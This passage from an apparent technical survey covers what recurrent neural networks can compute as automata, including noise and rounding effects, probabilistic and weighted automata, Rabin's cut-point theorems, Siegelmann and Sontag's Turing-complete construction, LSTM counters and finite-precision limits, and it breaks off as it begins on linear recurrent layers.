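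*On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) generalises theorems that Rabin proved for finite probabilistic automata in 1963, and gives separate conditions for two effects of noise. Noise restricts a system to regular languages if it spreads the state out, so that the probability of landing in a small region is always small. It restricts the system to definite languages if any two starting points also lead to nearly the same distribution after enough steps. Bounded noise below the margin does not mix states this way, because a hidden state in the "even" region and one in the "odd" region can never reach the same place on the same input.

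The restriction to definite languages applies to strings of unlimited length and may not matter for strings of a given length. If an error occurs only when the noise exceeds 3.1 standard deviations in one direction, there is about one error in 1,000 steps. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises this threshold to 6.2 standard deviations and reduces the rate to about one error in three billion steps.

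### Rounding errors

Floating-point rounding is deterministic, so the same program makes the same errors on the same string every time, and each error has a limited size. The theorem on Gaussian noise therefore does not apply to it. In a stable construction, rounding acts like very weak bounded noise. For 32-bit numbers just below 1, a single rounding error is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸, compared with the margin of 0.266 for the one-unit memory. Carrasco and colleagues varied the number of significant digits in their simulations and found that the required H hardly changed, except in one type of two-state network that works with H close to zero. Rounding can even help, because in 32-bit arithmetic tanh(x) becomes exactly 1 once x exceeds about 9, so a memory with w = 10 holds exactly +1 or −1, as a threshold unit would.

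Small errors are more dangerous in networks that are exact in theory but do not correct them. Minsky's parity network with ReLU units is an example. Its values are whole numbers, so rounding never affects them. But suppose a disturbance once raises the active unit from 1 to 1.01. A threshold unit would restore the 1, whereas the ReLU passes 1.01 on to the next active unit. The excess also raises a unit for the wrong state to 0.01, because the bias of −1 no longer cancels its input. The total for the wrong state grows by another 0.01 with each later symbol, and after about 100 symbols the network's output no longer distinguishes "even" from "odd".

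Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that no choice of weights lets a large class of networks correct such errors. In these networks, the update for each symbol is affine in the hidden state, meaning that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant. Reading a string that returns every automaton state to itself, such as 11 for parity, applies an affine map that leaves the codes for "even" and "odd" unchanged. An affine map that fixes two points also fixes every point on the line through them, so an error that moves the hidden state along this line is still there, at full size, after the string. In the one-unit parity network that multiplies its state by +1 or −1, a unit that starts at 1.01 instead of 1 only ever takes the values 1.01 and −1.01. A single error of this size is harmless, but new errors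 add to old ones.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, a counter modulo 6 and permutations of three objects. A tanh network and a network with a gate that depends on the hidden state kept at least 90% accuracy up to 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. None of eleven affine architectures did, even counting only the best run for each. Several of them did reach 1,000 on parity, and one did on the permutations, so the theorem does not predict failure at any particular length. When they disturbed the hidden state at step 20, the error in the tanh network shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

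With ReLU in place of tanh, the trained network still reached 1,000 symbols on the permutation task. The drift in Minsky's ReLU network therefore comes from its hand-set weights, which pass errors on without shrinking them, and not from the activation function alone.

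## What changes when the state is a vector of probabilities?

In the networks so far, a state unit with a value between 0 and 1 was a sign of error, but in a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), such values represent the probability of being in each state. Each input symbol moves probability between the states, so the automaton accepts a string with a certain probability instead of either accepting or rejecting it. Rabin (1963) developed the general theory of these machines in *Probabilistic Automata*, partly because real circuits behave randomly when their components fail.

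Papers on PFAs usually write the state as a row vector s, which reverses the conventions used so far. Row i of the transition matrix T(a) now lists the probabilities of moving from qᵢ to each state on the symbol a. Its entries are never negative, and each row adds up to 1, which makes the matrix row-stochastic. The update is s ← s T(a), and the first symbol's matrix now stands on the left:

p(x) = π T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(x_L) f.

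Here p(x) is the probability of accepting the string x, π is the initial distribution over states, and f is a column vector with a 1 for each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. A DFA is the special case in which every row of each transition matrix contains a single 1.

Rabin's main example, which he credits to E. F. Moore, has two states. It starts in q₀, accepts in q₁, and has the matrices

T(0) = [1 0; 1/2 1/2] and T(1) = [1/2 1/2; 0 1].

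Reading a 0 halves the probability of q₁, and reading a 1 moves it halfway to 1. On the string 1101, the state goes from (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (5/8, 3/8) and (5/16, 11/16). In binary, 11/16 is 0.1011, and the digits after the point are the string in reverse. The same holds for every string, so the input can be recovered from these two numbers, except for any zeros at its beginning.

### Weighted automata and linear networks

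If the entries can be any real numbers, the same formula defines a weighted automaton, whose output need not be a probability. For example, with T(0) = [1 0; 0 1], T(1) = [1 1; 0 1], π = (1, 0) and f = (0, 1), the output is the number of 1s in the string. Path counts in an NFA, computed without thresholds, are another example.

*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2018) proved that weighted automata with n states compute exactly the same functions as second-order networks with n linear hidden units and one-hot inputs. The proof is the correspondence described earlier, in which the network's weights are the stacked transition matrices. A PFA is therefore a linear second-order network whose weights are probabilities.

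A counterpart to the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute a given function. It uses a table with a row for every string u, a column for every string v, and the output on uv as the entry. The minimal number of states is the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows. In the counting example, the entry is the number of 1s in u plus the number in v, and the rank is 2. Spectral learning reconstructs the automaton's matrices from a large enough finite block of the table. Rabusseau and colleagues extended this method to linear second-order networks with continuous inputs and proved that its estimates converge to the right function as the data grow.

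However, different matrices can produce the same function. For any invertible matrix M, replacing π with πM, each T(a) with M⁻¹T(a)M, and f with M⁻¹f leaves every output unchanged, because each M cancels with the next M⁻¹.

### Turning probabilities into decisions

To define a language with a PFA, Rabin chose a number λ, the cut-point, and accepted the strings x with p(x) > λ. In Moore's example, a cut-point of 1/2 gives the strings that end in 1 and contain at least one other 1. This language is regular, but a cut-point of 1/√2 gives a nonregular language.

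Rabin's proof is a counting argument. The values p(x) are dense between 0 and 1, so different cut-points give different languages. That makes uncountably many languages, but only countably many languages are regular. A more direct argument shows which cut-points give nonregular languages. Reversing every string in a language does not affect whether it is regular, so we can read the digits of p(x) in their usual order. If the digits read so far match those of λ, the string is in the language only if its remaining digits form a larger number than the remaining digits of λ. An irrational λ has infinitely many different remainders, and a DFA would need a separate state for each, so the language is not regular. A rational λ has only finitely many, so its language is regular.

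A machine with two states and rational weights can thus recognize a language that no finite automaton can, but only with unlimited precision. It accepts the string 10ⁿ1 with probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, so with a cut-point of 1/2 the margin halves with each additional 0. Rabin considered using such a machine in practice by running it many times on the same string and counting acceptances. For n = 18 the margin is about one in a million, and determining whether the acceptance probability is above or below the cut-point takes on the order of a trillion runs.

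Rabin therefore called a cut-point isolated if some δ > 0 separates it from every p(x). For any desired reliability, some fixed number of runs is then enough for every string, and the language is always regular. Ben-Hur and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Reading the same continuation never increases the distance between two state distributions. If two strings are inequivalent, some continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. The two acceptance probabilities then differ by at least 2δ, so the distributions after the two strings must already have been some minimum distance apart. Only finitely many probability vectors can all be at least that far from one another. For n states, one of them accepting, Rabin's bound on the size of the equivalent DFA is (1 + 1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹.

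A small PFA can replace a larger DFA, but with a smaller margin. Suppose we change Moore's matrices so that a 0 divides the probability of q₁ by three and a 1 moves it two thirds of the way to 1. The probability is then at least 2/3 for strings that end in 1 and at most 1/3 for all others, so a cut-point of 1/2 gives the language "ends in 1" with a margin of 1/6. A higher cut-point gives the strings that end in at least ten 1s, and the same method works for any other number. A DFA needs eleven states to recognize the language for ten, while the PFA still has two, but its margin is at most 1/118,098. *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* (Kilian, 1985) proves that no algorithm can decide, for a general PFA, whether a cut-point is isolated, meaning that it has a positive margin.

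Rabin's third result is that automata with an isolated cut-point recognise only definite languages if every transition has a positive probability, as in a circuit where any failure is possible. If Δ is the smallest entry in the matrices, each symbol multiplies the influence of everything before it by at most 1 − 2Δ. Once (1 − 2Δ)ᵏ is below 2δ, the last k symbols determine whether the input is accepted. This result is the finite counterpart of the theorem on Gaussian noise.

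Both conditions are necessary. In the earlier example of a parity bit that noise flips with probability 0.001 per step, all entries are positive, and the bit is right with probability 1/2 + 0.998ᵗ/2 after t symbols. With a cut-point of exactly 1/2, the automaton therefore recognizes parity at every length, although parity is not definite. The cut-point is not isolated, because the margin above 1/2 tends to zero as t grows.

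### Simulating a PFA with a PFA

Dhayalkar's *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* presents a network that starts with π, multiplies by T(a) for each symbol a, and adds up the entries for accepting states. For automata without ε-moves, this calculation defines the acceptance probability, so the simulation theorem follows directly from the definition. Like the NFA network, this one is an unrolled second-order network, but its units are linear. The paper reports perfect agreement in experiments with the standard forward algorithm for such models, which multiplies the same matrices.

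The definition alone is not enough to handle ε-moves, and the paper gives two incompatible formulas for them. According to its lemma, repeating s ← s T(ε) reaches the closure in at most n steps. This is the earlier NFA rule without the threshold, and it has the same fault of leaving out the option to make no further move.

The lemma's experiment used random stochastic matrices and repeated the update until it converged. When all entries of such a matrix are positive, every starting state converges to the same distribution, so applying this "closure" after each symbol would erase the automaton's memory of the string.

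In the simulation theorem, Dhayalkar uses a sum instead:

C = I + T(ε) + T(ε)² + … + T(ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

The theorem assumes that T(ε) is stochastic. Each of the n terms therefore preserves the total probability, so their sum multiplies it by n. With six states, one closure raises the total from 1 to 6. The entries of sC are the expected numbers of visits to each state during the first n − 1 ε-moves, counting the start, but the next update requires the probability that the automaton has stopped in each state.

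A correct formula needs a rule for stopping. Let the i-th row of T(ε) add up to eᵢ, the probability that the automaton makes an ε-move from qᵢ, so that with probability 1 − eᵢ it stops there and reads the next symbol. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − eᵢ. The probability of stopping after exactly m moves is given by T(ε)ᵐD, and adding up all m gives

C = (I + T(ε) + T(ε)² + …) D = (I − T(ε))⁻¹ D.

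Each row of this matrix sums to 1 if the automaton can eventually stop from every state. If T(ε) is stochastic, then D is zero and the automaton never reads another symbol, so the theorem's assumption rules out any closure.

For example, suppose A and B each move to the other with probability 1/2 and otherwise stop. The formula gives C = [2/3 1/3; 1/3 2/3]. Stopping the series after n = 2 terms would give [1/2 1/4; 1/4 1/2] and lose a quarter of the probability, because the automaton can move between A and B any number of times. With the correct C, we can replace π with πC and each T(a) with T(a)C to get a PFA without ε-moves, and the simulation works.

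### What the learning experiment measured

Dhayalkar calls learnability the central result. According to the proposition, gradient descent can bring the network arbitrarily close to the acceptance probabilities in its training data. In the proof, Dhayalkar only observes that suitable matrices exist and adds "given sufficient optimization and capacity". The proof does not show that gradient descent finds these matrices, and it does not cover strings outside the training data.

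The experiment used random PFAs of two sizes, with ε-moves added at a rate of 0.3 per state. The smaller automata had 6 states and two symbols, with 1,000 training strings of 2 to 10 symbols. The larger automata had 50 states and 26 symbols, with 10,000 training strings of 2 to 100 symbols. Strings were labeled accept or reject at a threshold of 0.5, rather than with probabilities as in the proposition. After five passes through the training data, average accuracy over five runs was 1.0 for the smaller automata and 0.9976 for the larger. Dhayalkar reports a test set of 100 strings per run, but average accuracy over five such runs must be a multiple of 0.002, so 0.9976 cannot come from test sets of that size.

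These accuracies mean little without the proportion of accepted strings, which Dhayalkar does not report. In many of the larger automata, that proportion was probably close to 0% or 100%. Dhayalkar drew the rows of the matrices from Dirichlet distributions. If we assume that these made all probability vectors equally likely, and ignore the ε-moves, then with 50 states the acceptance probability of most strings is within 0.02 of the fraction of states that accept, because it averages over many random rows. Practically every string is therefore above the threshold if 27 or more states accept, and below it if 23 or fewer do. When each state has an even chance of being accepting, about two thirds of automata fall into one of these two groups, and a network that always gives the same answer would be almost perfect on them.

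The printed formula for ε-moves would make the task even easier. If 30% of the states have ε-moves with a total probability of 1 and the rest have none, the formula multiplies the sum of the state vector by about 1.4 per symbol, or about 35 after ten symbols. Nearly every string of more than a few symbols would then have an acceptance value above 0.5. The trained model also applied a sigmoid to its output. The sigmoid of a number between 0 and 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.73, so a network with correct probabilities would accept every string unless there was further scaling, which Dhayalkar does not mention. A baseline that always gives the same answer would show whether any of this affected the scores.

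There was also little long-range memory to learn. Under the same assumption about the rows, reading one symbol typically shrinks the difference between two state distributions to about a third of its size with 6 states and about a seventh with 50. After five symbols, less than 1% of the difference remains, so strings of 100 symbols are hardly more demanding than strings of five. By Rabin's theorem, such automata recognise only definite languages if the threshold is isolated. The trained network has the same restriction because it normalised the rows of its matrices with a softmax, which makes every probability positive. Parity would have been a harder test, since the network could represent it only with a margin that shrinks to zero as strings get longer.

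Even perfect accuracy on a balanced test set would not support the claim that training recovers the underlying PFA. Rabin proved that if all transition probabilities are positive and the cut-point is isolated, any automaton with sufficiently similar probabilities accepts the same language. Different transition matrices can therefore produce correct decisions on every string.

Exact acceptance probabilities would not determine the transition matrices either. If a matrix M is close to the identity and leaves the start vector, the accepting vector f and the column of ones unchanged, then replacing each T(a) with M⁻¹T(a)M preserves every acceptance probability. The new matrices are still stochastic if all the old entries were positive. Without ε-moves, M has (n − 1)(n − 2) free parameters, or 20 for six states and 2,352 for fifty. Dhayalkar never compares the learned matrices with the true ones.

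### Networks that generate strings

A language model is a different kind of probabilistic device. It assigns a probability to every string so that all of them together add up to 1, usually by predicting one symbol at a time:

p(y₁ … y_T) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) … p(end | y₁ … y_T).

A PFA can generate strings in this way if, in each state, the probabilities of all pairs of symbol and next state, plus the probability of stopping, add up to 1. In the PFAs above, the input determines the symbol, so the probabilities add up to 1 for each symbol separately. A generating PFA is deterministic if it has one start state and each pair of state and symbol has at most one possible next state, so that only the choice of the next symbol or of stopping is random.

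Svete and Cotterell proved that language models based on Elman networks with threshold units are equivalent to deterministic generating PFAs. A network of threshold units is a DFA, and each hidden state determines the probabilities of the next symbol, so every such language model is a deterministic PFA. For the converse, Svete and Cotterell use Minsky's state–symbol units and add an output matrix. The column for the unit (q, a) holds the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities in state q, with −∞ for a probability of zero. A softmax turns these logarithms back into probabilities.

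Nondeterministic generating PFAs can do more. In Svete and Cotterell's example, the automaton first generates an a and moves to one of two states with equal probability. One state then generates b with probability 0.9 and ends the string with c otherwise, while the other generates b with probability only 0.1. The string abⁿc has probability

0.5 · 0.9ⁿ · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.1ⁿ · 0.9.

Every b makes it more likely that the automaton is in the first state. The probability of another b is 0.5 after a, 0.82 after ab and 0.890 after abb, and it approaches 0.9 without reaching it. A deterministic automaton would need a new state for each of these values, so no network of threshold units matches the distribution exactly, whatever its size. (A few states are enough to come very close.)

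### Why the square-root saving disappears

Indyk's construction recognises any regular language with order √n units for an automaton with n states. Accepting or rejecting a string requires only one bit of information about the state, but a language model must produce a whole distribution over next symbols, and its output scores are weighted sums of the hidden units. Svete and Cotterell consider automata whose n next-symbol distributions are linearly independent. The output matrix then needs at least n columns, one for each hidden unit, so the network needs at least n units.

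This argument requires at least as many symbols as states. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Svete, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the expected bound as the smaller of the two numbers, counting the end of the string as a symbol. For a binary alphabet, that would be only three units.

Even with two symbols, an automaton with n states requires n hidden units for almost all choices of probabilities. In each state, the log of the ratio of the two symbols' probabilities must be a weighted sum of the D hidden units. If the states' binary codes are fixed, varying the D weights can produce only a D-dimensional set of lists of n log-ratios, one per state. There are finitely many ways to choose the codes, so if D is less than n, almost all lists are impossible to produce. For 2²⁰ states, the minimum is about a million units, compared with order 1,024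 for recognising a language. Fewer units can suffice if the states' distributions have enough structure in common.

Svete and Cotterell go further and conclude that k symbols require size proportional to nk, which would make Minsky's construction optimal. Their argument for the factor k relies on the three-state automaton, but nine units can simulate that automaton with any alphabet. Each unit stands for a pair of successive states, and the network also works for language models because the output weights of the unit (p, q) can hold the probabilities for q. The number of units needed for most automata with n states therefore lies between n and the smaller of nk and n². For a binary alphabet, Minsky's 2n units are within a factor of two of the minimum.

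### Storing the whole distribution

Svete and colleagues showed that an Elman network with ReLU units can also simulate nondeterministic generating PFAs. The network uses nk units, as Minsky's construction does, but their values are probabilities. After the network has read a string whose last symbol is a, the unit (q, a) holds the probability of generating that string and ending in state q. The units for all other symbols hold 0.

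The recurrent weights are the transition probabilities. The input weights and biases work as in Minsky's network, so units for the current symbol keep their totals. Every other unit's total is a probability minus 1, which is at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0.

In the example above, the units for b hold 0.45 and 0.05 after ab. After another b, they hold 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The recurrent weights also send 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the unit for c, but the bias removes it. Dividing by the sum of the hidden values gives 0.988 and 0.012, the probabilities of the two states given the string so far, and these determine the distribution of the next symbol. The output stage has to perform this division, or take logarithms before a softmax, so it is no longer linear. This kind of construction can also use fewer states, because an equivalent deterministic automaton, where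 one exists, may be exponentially larger.

Svete and colleagues prove that a network with a more ordinary output stage, a feedforward network followed by a softmax, can approximate the distribution over strings as closely as desired. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' string probabilities. Small errors at each symbol could accumulate on long strings, but sufficiently long strings have so little total probability that they hardly affect this sum.

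The exact simulation needs precision that grows in proportion to the length of the string. In the example, both hidden values shrink with every b, and after about 970 b's both are below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number. With any fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many hidden states and is again equivalent to a deterministic PFA.

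## Are recurrent networks finite automata or Turing machines?

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one cell at a time. It can carry out any algorithm, so it can recognize languages like aⁿbⁿ. A recurrent network can match a Turing machine if it computes with exact rational numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) gave a construction for this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*. If the network's hidden state has only finitely many possible values, however, it is a finite automaton.

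### A stack stored in one number

Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. One holds the cells to the left of the machine's head and the other holds the rest, with the cell nearest the head on top of each. Moving the head means taking an entry off one stack and putting it on the other.

Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack in a single unit, as a fraction q written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, the digit 3 stands for the bit 1, and the top of the stack comes first. An empty stack is 0. Their activation function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything lower into 0 and anything higher into 1. The stack operations are then:

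- push the bit a: q/4 + (2a + 1)/4
- read the top bit: a = σ(4q − 2)
- pop the top bit a: 4q − 2a − 1
- test whether the stack has any entries: σ(4q)

| Operation | Stack, top first | q | q in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty | 0 | 0 |
| push 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| push 0 | 0, 1 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| push 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 |
| pop | 0, 1 | 7/16 | 0.13 |

Before the pop, 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so σ gives a top bit of 1. The pop then computes 55/16 − 3 = 7/16, which restores the earlier value exactly.

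In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, the stack's value q is below 1/2 if the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1, so a continuous activation function can read the top bit. With ordinary binary fractions, the stacks 0, 1, 1, …, 1 and 1 would have the values 0.011…1 and 0.1, which get arbitrarily close as the first stack grows. No continuous function can give 0 for every stack of the first form and 1 for the second.

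The network must also choose between operations, although its units only add. Suppose the unit c is 1 when the machine pops and 0 when it leaves the stack alone. The new value is

σ(4q − 2a + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

If c = 1, the second term is 0 and the first is the popped stack. If c = 0, the first term is 0 because q is less than 1, and the second is q. This construction refuted Jordan Pollack's conjecture that a network of this power needs units that multiply. Each machine step takes four network updates. A network for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, needs 1,058 units. The first version of the result, Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), gave a bound of 100,000.

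### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is exact rational arithmetic. Each push adds one base-4 digit, or two bits, to that stack's number, and a machine step pushes at most one entry onto each stack. After t steps, each of the two numbers may therefore have grown by 2t bits, or two million bits after a million steps.

The second assumption is unlimited time. The network first reads the whole input into one stack and then runs for as long as the Turing machine would. Siegelmann and Sontag describe the simulation as taking linear time, but *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that this means linear in the machine's running time, which is unbounded. As a result, no algorithm can decide whether a given unit in such a network will ever output 0. For a network of threshold units, an algorithm can decide this by running the network until a state repeats.

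Theorists still use this model. Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, proved that for every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, a single ReLU network with at most 5,320 hidden units approximates the function as closely as desired if the network runs long enough. They also showed that no fixed number of updates is enough to approximate a curve such as x² with arbitrary accuracy, because after a given number of updates the output of a network of fixed size has a limited number of straight pieces.

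On real hardware the stacks soon overflow. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in code. One version makes a single update per machine step and uses base 40 instead of base 4, so each pop multiplies any rounding error by 40. Bates calculates that about nine pops are reliable with 64-bit numbers, which is enough to check bracket strings of eight symbols.

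### Counting the states

A hidden state made of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(db) values. For ten units and 32-bit numbers, that is 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. For 1,024 units and 16-bit numbers, it is about 10⁴⁹³². Like a network of threshold units, such a network is a DFA with at most 2^(db) states. Running it for extra steps after the input ends does not make it more powerful, because it either produces an output before its state repeats or never produces one, so the state at the end of the input determines the result.

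This proves that no such network recognises aⁿbⁿ for every n. But the proof guarantees an error only when there are more possible values of n than hidden states, and nobody will ever run a network on a string of 10⁹⁶ symbols. By the same argument, a laptop is also a finite automaton. It is more useful to ask how much a network can remember about an input of n symbols, which differs between architectures.

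### Networks that count

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared networks that make one update per input symbol. An LSTM keeps memory cells with the update

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g.

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, the candidate g lies between −1 and 1, and all three depend on the current symbol and the previous output. When f = i = 1, the cell's value goes up by one if g = 1 and down by one if g = −1. The value stays the same when f = 1 and i = 0, and resets to 0 when both gates are 0.

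The GRU, a related and somewhat simpler network, has the update

h(t) = z · h(t−1) + (1 − z) · u,

where z lies between 0 and 1 and u between −1 and 1. This is a weighted average, so h never leaves the interval from −1 to 1 and cannot count in steps of one. An Elman network with tanh units has the same limitation. With ReLU units it can count, using one unit for increments and another for decrements.

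An LSTM can therefore simulate a simple counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a few integer counters that it can raise, lower, reset and test for zero. Such a machine can recognize aⁿbⁿ with one counter and aⁿbⁿcⁿ with two. If it takes one step per symbol, it cannot recognize palindromes with any number of counters.

A fixed number of bits limits counters as well as stacks, although Weiss and colleagues present their result as one about finite precision. In 32-bit floating point, counting by ones stops at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number rounds back to it. The limit on stacks is much tighter, since the same 32-bit number can hold a stack of only twelve 1s. A counter needs about log₂ n bits after n symbols, while a stack of n bits needs on the order of n.

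### Weights scaled to infinity

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* makes this distinction precise by multiplying all of a network's weights and biases by a number N and letting N grow to infinity. Sigmoid gates then approach 0 or 1, and tanh units approach −1 or 1. A network in this limit is called saturated, and its limiting behavior determines which strings it accepts.

A saturated Elman network with k tanh units has at most 2ᵏ states in the paper's count, however long the input. Each cell of a saturated LSTM holds a whole number between −n and n after n symbols, so k cells have at most (2n + 1)ᵏ joint values. The theorems for an input of n symbols can be set beside the exact construction:

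| Network | Possible memory states | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated Elman network or GRU | constant | regular |
| Saturated LSTM with k cells | order nᵏ | all simple counter languages, but not mirrored strings |
| Siegelmann and Sontag's stack | 2ⁿ | all that a Turing machine recognises, given time |

A mirrored string is a binary string w, then a separator, then w reversed. To recognize these strings, a network must be in a different state for every w when it reaches the separator. There are about 10³⁰ strings w of 100 bits, but an LSTM with ten cells has only about 10²⁶ combinations of cell values and output gates, too few to give each w its own state. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) adds that a saturated LSTM tests its counters slightly differently from a classical counter machine. For example, it can check directly whether a count is at most 5,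 whereas the classical machine can check only whether it is 0.

The theorems for the gated networks need a condition missing from the paper's definition of saturation. Suppose all the weights and the bias of the GRU's gate z are zero. Multiplying them by N leaves z at 1/2. If u approaches 1 for the symbol 1 and −1 for the symbol 0, each symbol moves h halfway towards 1 or −1. This is Moore's probabilistic automaton on a different scale, and a readout with an irrational threshold then recognises a nonregular language. Likewise, an LSTM whose forget gate f stays at 1/2 can have 2ⁿ cell values, although the theorem's bound is only of order nᵏ. The results hold if one excludes gates with an input of exactly zero. This is a small exclusion, because the slightest change to a weight moves a gate off that point.

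In 2020 Merrill, Weiss and colleagues extended the theory to a hierarchy based on how fast a network's memory grows, as before, and whether a weighted automaton can compute its hidden state. They proved that no weighted automaton can compute the LSTM's hidden state. This separates the LSTM from the QRNN, a simpler network that can also count but whose gates depend only on the input, not on the hidden state.

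These theorems all concern weights in the limit. For any given length, some finite N gives the right answers on all shorter strings, but a counting network may need a larger N for longer ones. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such weights. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden dimensions on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, and its cell values rose during the a's and fell during the b's. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39, well within the training range. On 1,000 test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

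The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not fully saturated. In the paper's illustration, a network that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b needs about 101 b's to return to zero after 100 a's. The trained network had learned an approximation of the exact counter that the theorem describes.

### One, two or three analog units

Siegelmann and Sontag's network has many units that can hold fractions. Šíma (2021), in *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages*, starts from a network of threshold units and adds such analog units one at a time, with rational weights and exact arithmetic:

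| Analog units | Languages |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly the regular languages |
| 1 | all regular and some nonregular languages, but not aⁿbⁿ |
| 2 | at least all that a deterministic automaton with one stack recognises, including aⁿbⁿ |
| 3 or more | all that a Turing machine recognises |

The second row is odd because one analog unit can recognise some languages that even a nondeterministic automaton with a stack cannot. These languages arise in the same way as Rabin's cut-point languages. The unit reads the string as a number in some base and compares it with a threshold. In one of Šíma's examples, the base is 27/8 and the threshold is 1/4. If the base is a whole number and all weights are rational, the language is regular, as it was for Moore's automaton with a rational cut-point.

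A network with one analog unit cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ, even with arbitrary real weights. Šíma extended this result to every nonregular language that a deterministic automaton with one stack can recognise, provided that the network takes a bounded number of steps per symbol. The proof shows that aⁿbⁿ is the simplest of these languages, in the sense that a network that recognised any other could be used as a subroutine for recognising aⁿbⁿ. It remained open whether three analog units can do more than two.

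### How a number format becomes a monoid

Šíma's hierarchy exists only in exact arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits all its levels collapse to finite automata, but these need not be equally powerful, because the format also affects which automata a given update can produce. Nowak and colleagues analyse this in four steps:

1. The number format allows a finite set of hidden states.
2. For each input symbol, the update, including its rounding, is a map from this set to itself.
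3. Composing these maps in every possible order gives the network's transition monoid.
4. The network can recognise a language only if the transition monoid of the language's minimal DFA "divides" the network's monoid, meaning that one can obtain it by keeping some of the maps and treating some of those as equal.

The second step requires a fixed order of operations, because with rounding, the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1.

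Two stacked layers form a cascade, so a string's effect on the second layer is a list of maps, one for each possible starting state of the first layer. This list and the string's map on the first layer together describe the string's effect on the whole network. All such pairs of a map and a list form the wreath product of the two layers' monoids, and further layers extend the product in the same way.

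For two counters modulo 2, there are two maps for the first layer and four lists for the second, so the wreath product has eight elements. The wreath product is only an upper limit, because a network's wiring may not produce every element. For example, the cascade that counts modulo 4 produces only four of the eight.

### The same update in two formats

Nowak and colleagues apply this to layers in which each unit has the update

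z ← az + b,

where a and b depend on the layer's input but not on other units in the layer. Consider first floating-point numbers with a never negative. If one value of z is below another, multiplying by a, adding b and rounding can make them equal but can never reverse their order. Repeating any string therefore moves z in one direction until it stops, and z can never cycle between two values. Parity needs such a cycle, since 1 must swap "even" and "odd". Stacking layers does not help, because a wreath product of monoids without cycles has none either. These networks recognise only star-free languages.

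Unsigned integers behave differently because they wrap around when they overflow. With four bits, 15 + 1 is 0. Let a always be 1, and let b be 8 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. If z starts at 15, each 1 switches it between 15 and 7, so the network recognises parity. In floating point, the same update would take z from 15 to 23, then 31 and so on, and z would never return to 15.

According to the paper's abstract, unsigned integers allow every counter with an even modulus, but its theorems allow only powers of 2. With four bits, the reversible maps z ← az + b are the 128 with an odd a, and they form a group. A counter modulo 6 contains a counter modulo 3, which would need an element of order 3, but the group has none because 3 does not divide 128. More bits do not help, because the size of the group is always a power of 2. Stacking layers does not help either. Floating-point networks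 with negative values of a recognise the same languages as unsigned-integer networks, but may need more layers. For example, a counter modulo 4 takes two layers in floating point and one with unsigned integers.

Rounding rules can even act as the activation function in a network that has none. Suppose a number format clips all values to the range from −100 to 100, and a network subtracts 100 from a number and then adds it back. The number 30 becomes −70 and then 30 again, but −30 is clipped to −100 and then becomes 0. Together, the two steps compute a ReLU for every number in the format's range, so a network whose formula contains only additions and multiplications by constants can simulate any DFA.

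Nowak and colleagues also remark that Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, in floating point with a fixed order of operations, cannot even recognise all regular languages. While the 1992 network reads its input, its only growing memory is one stack, updated by q ← q/4 + (2a + 1)/4, where a is now the input bit. This update preserves order, so the argument about cycles applies and the network recognises only star-free languages, whatever Turing machine it was built to simulate. If that machine checks parity, the network fails on short strings. In 32-bit arithmetic, the stack for thirteen 1s rounds to exactly 1 and a fourteenth 1 leaves it unchanged, so the network gives both strings the same answer.

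## Which automata can the linear recurrent layers of recent language models represent?

An Elman network applies its activation function after every symbol, so it has to finish the 999th hidden state before it can start on the thousandth. This slows down training, because modern hardware is fast only when it can process many positions at once. Many recent language models therefore use linear recurrent layers, which have the update

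h(t) = A(x(t)) h(t−1) + b(x(t)).

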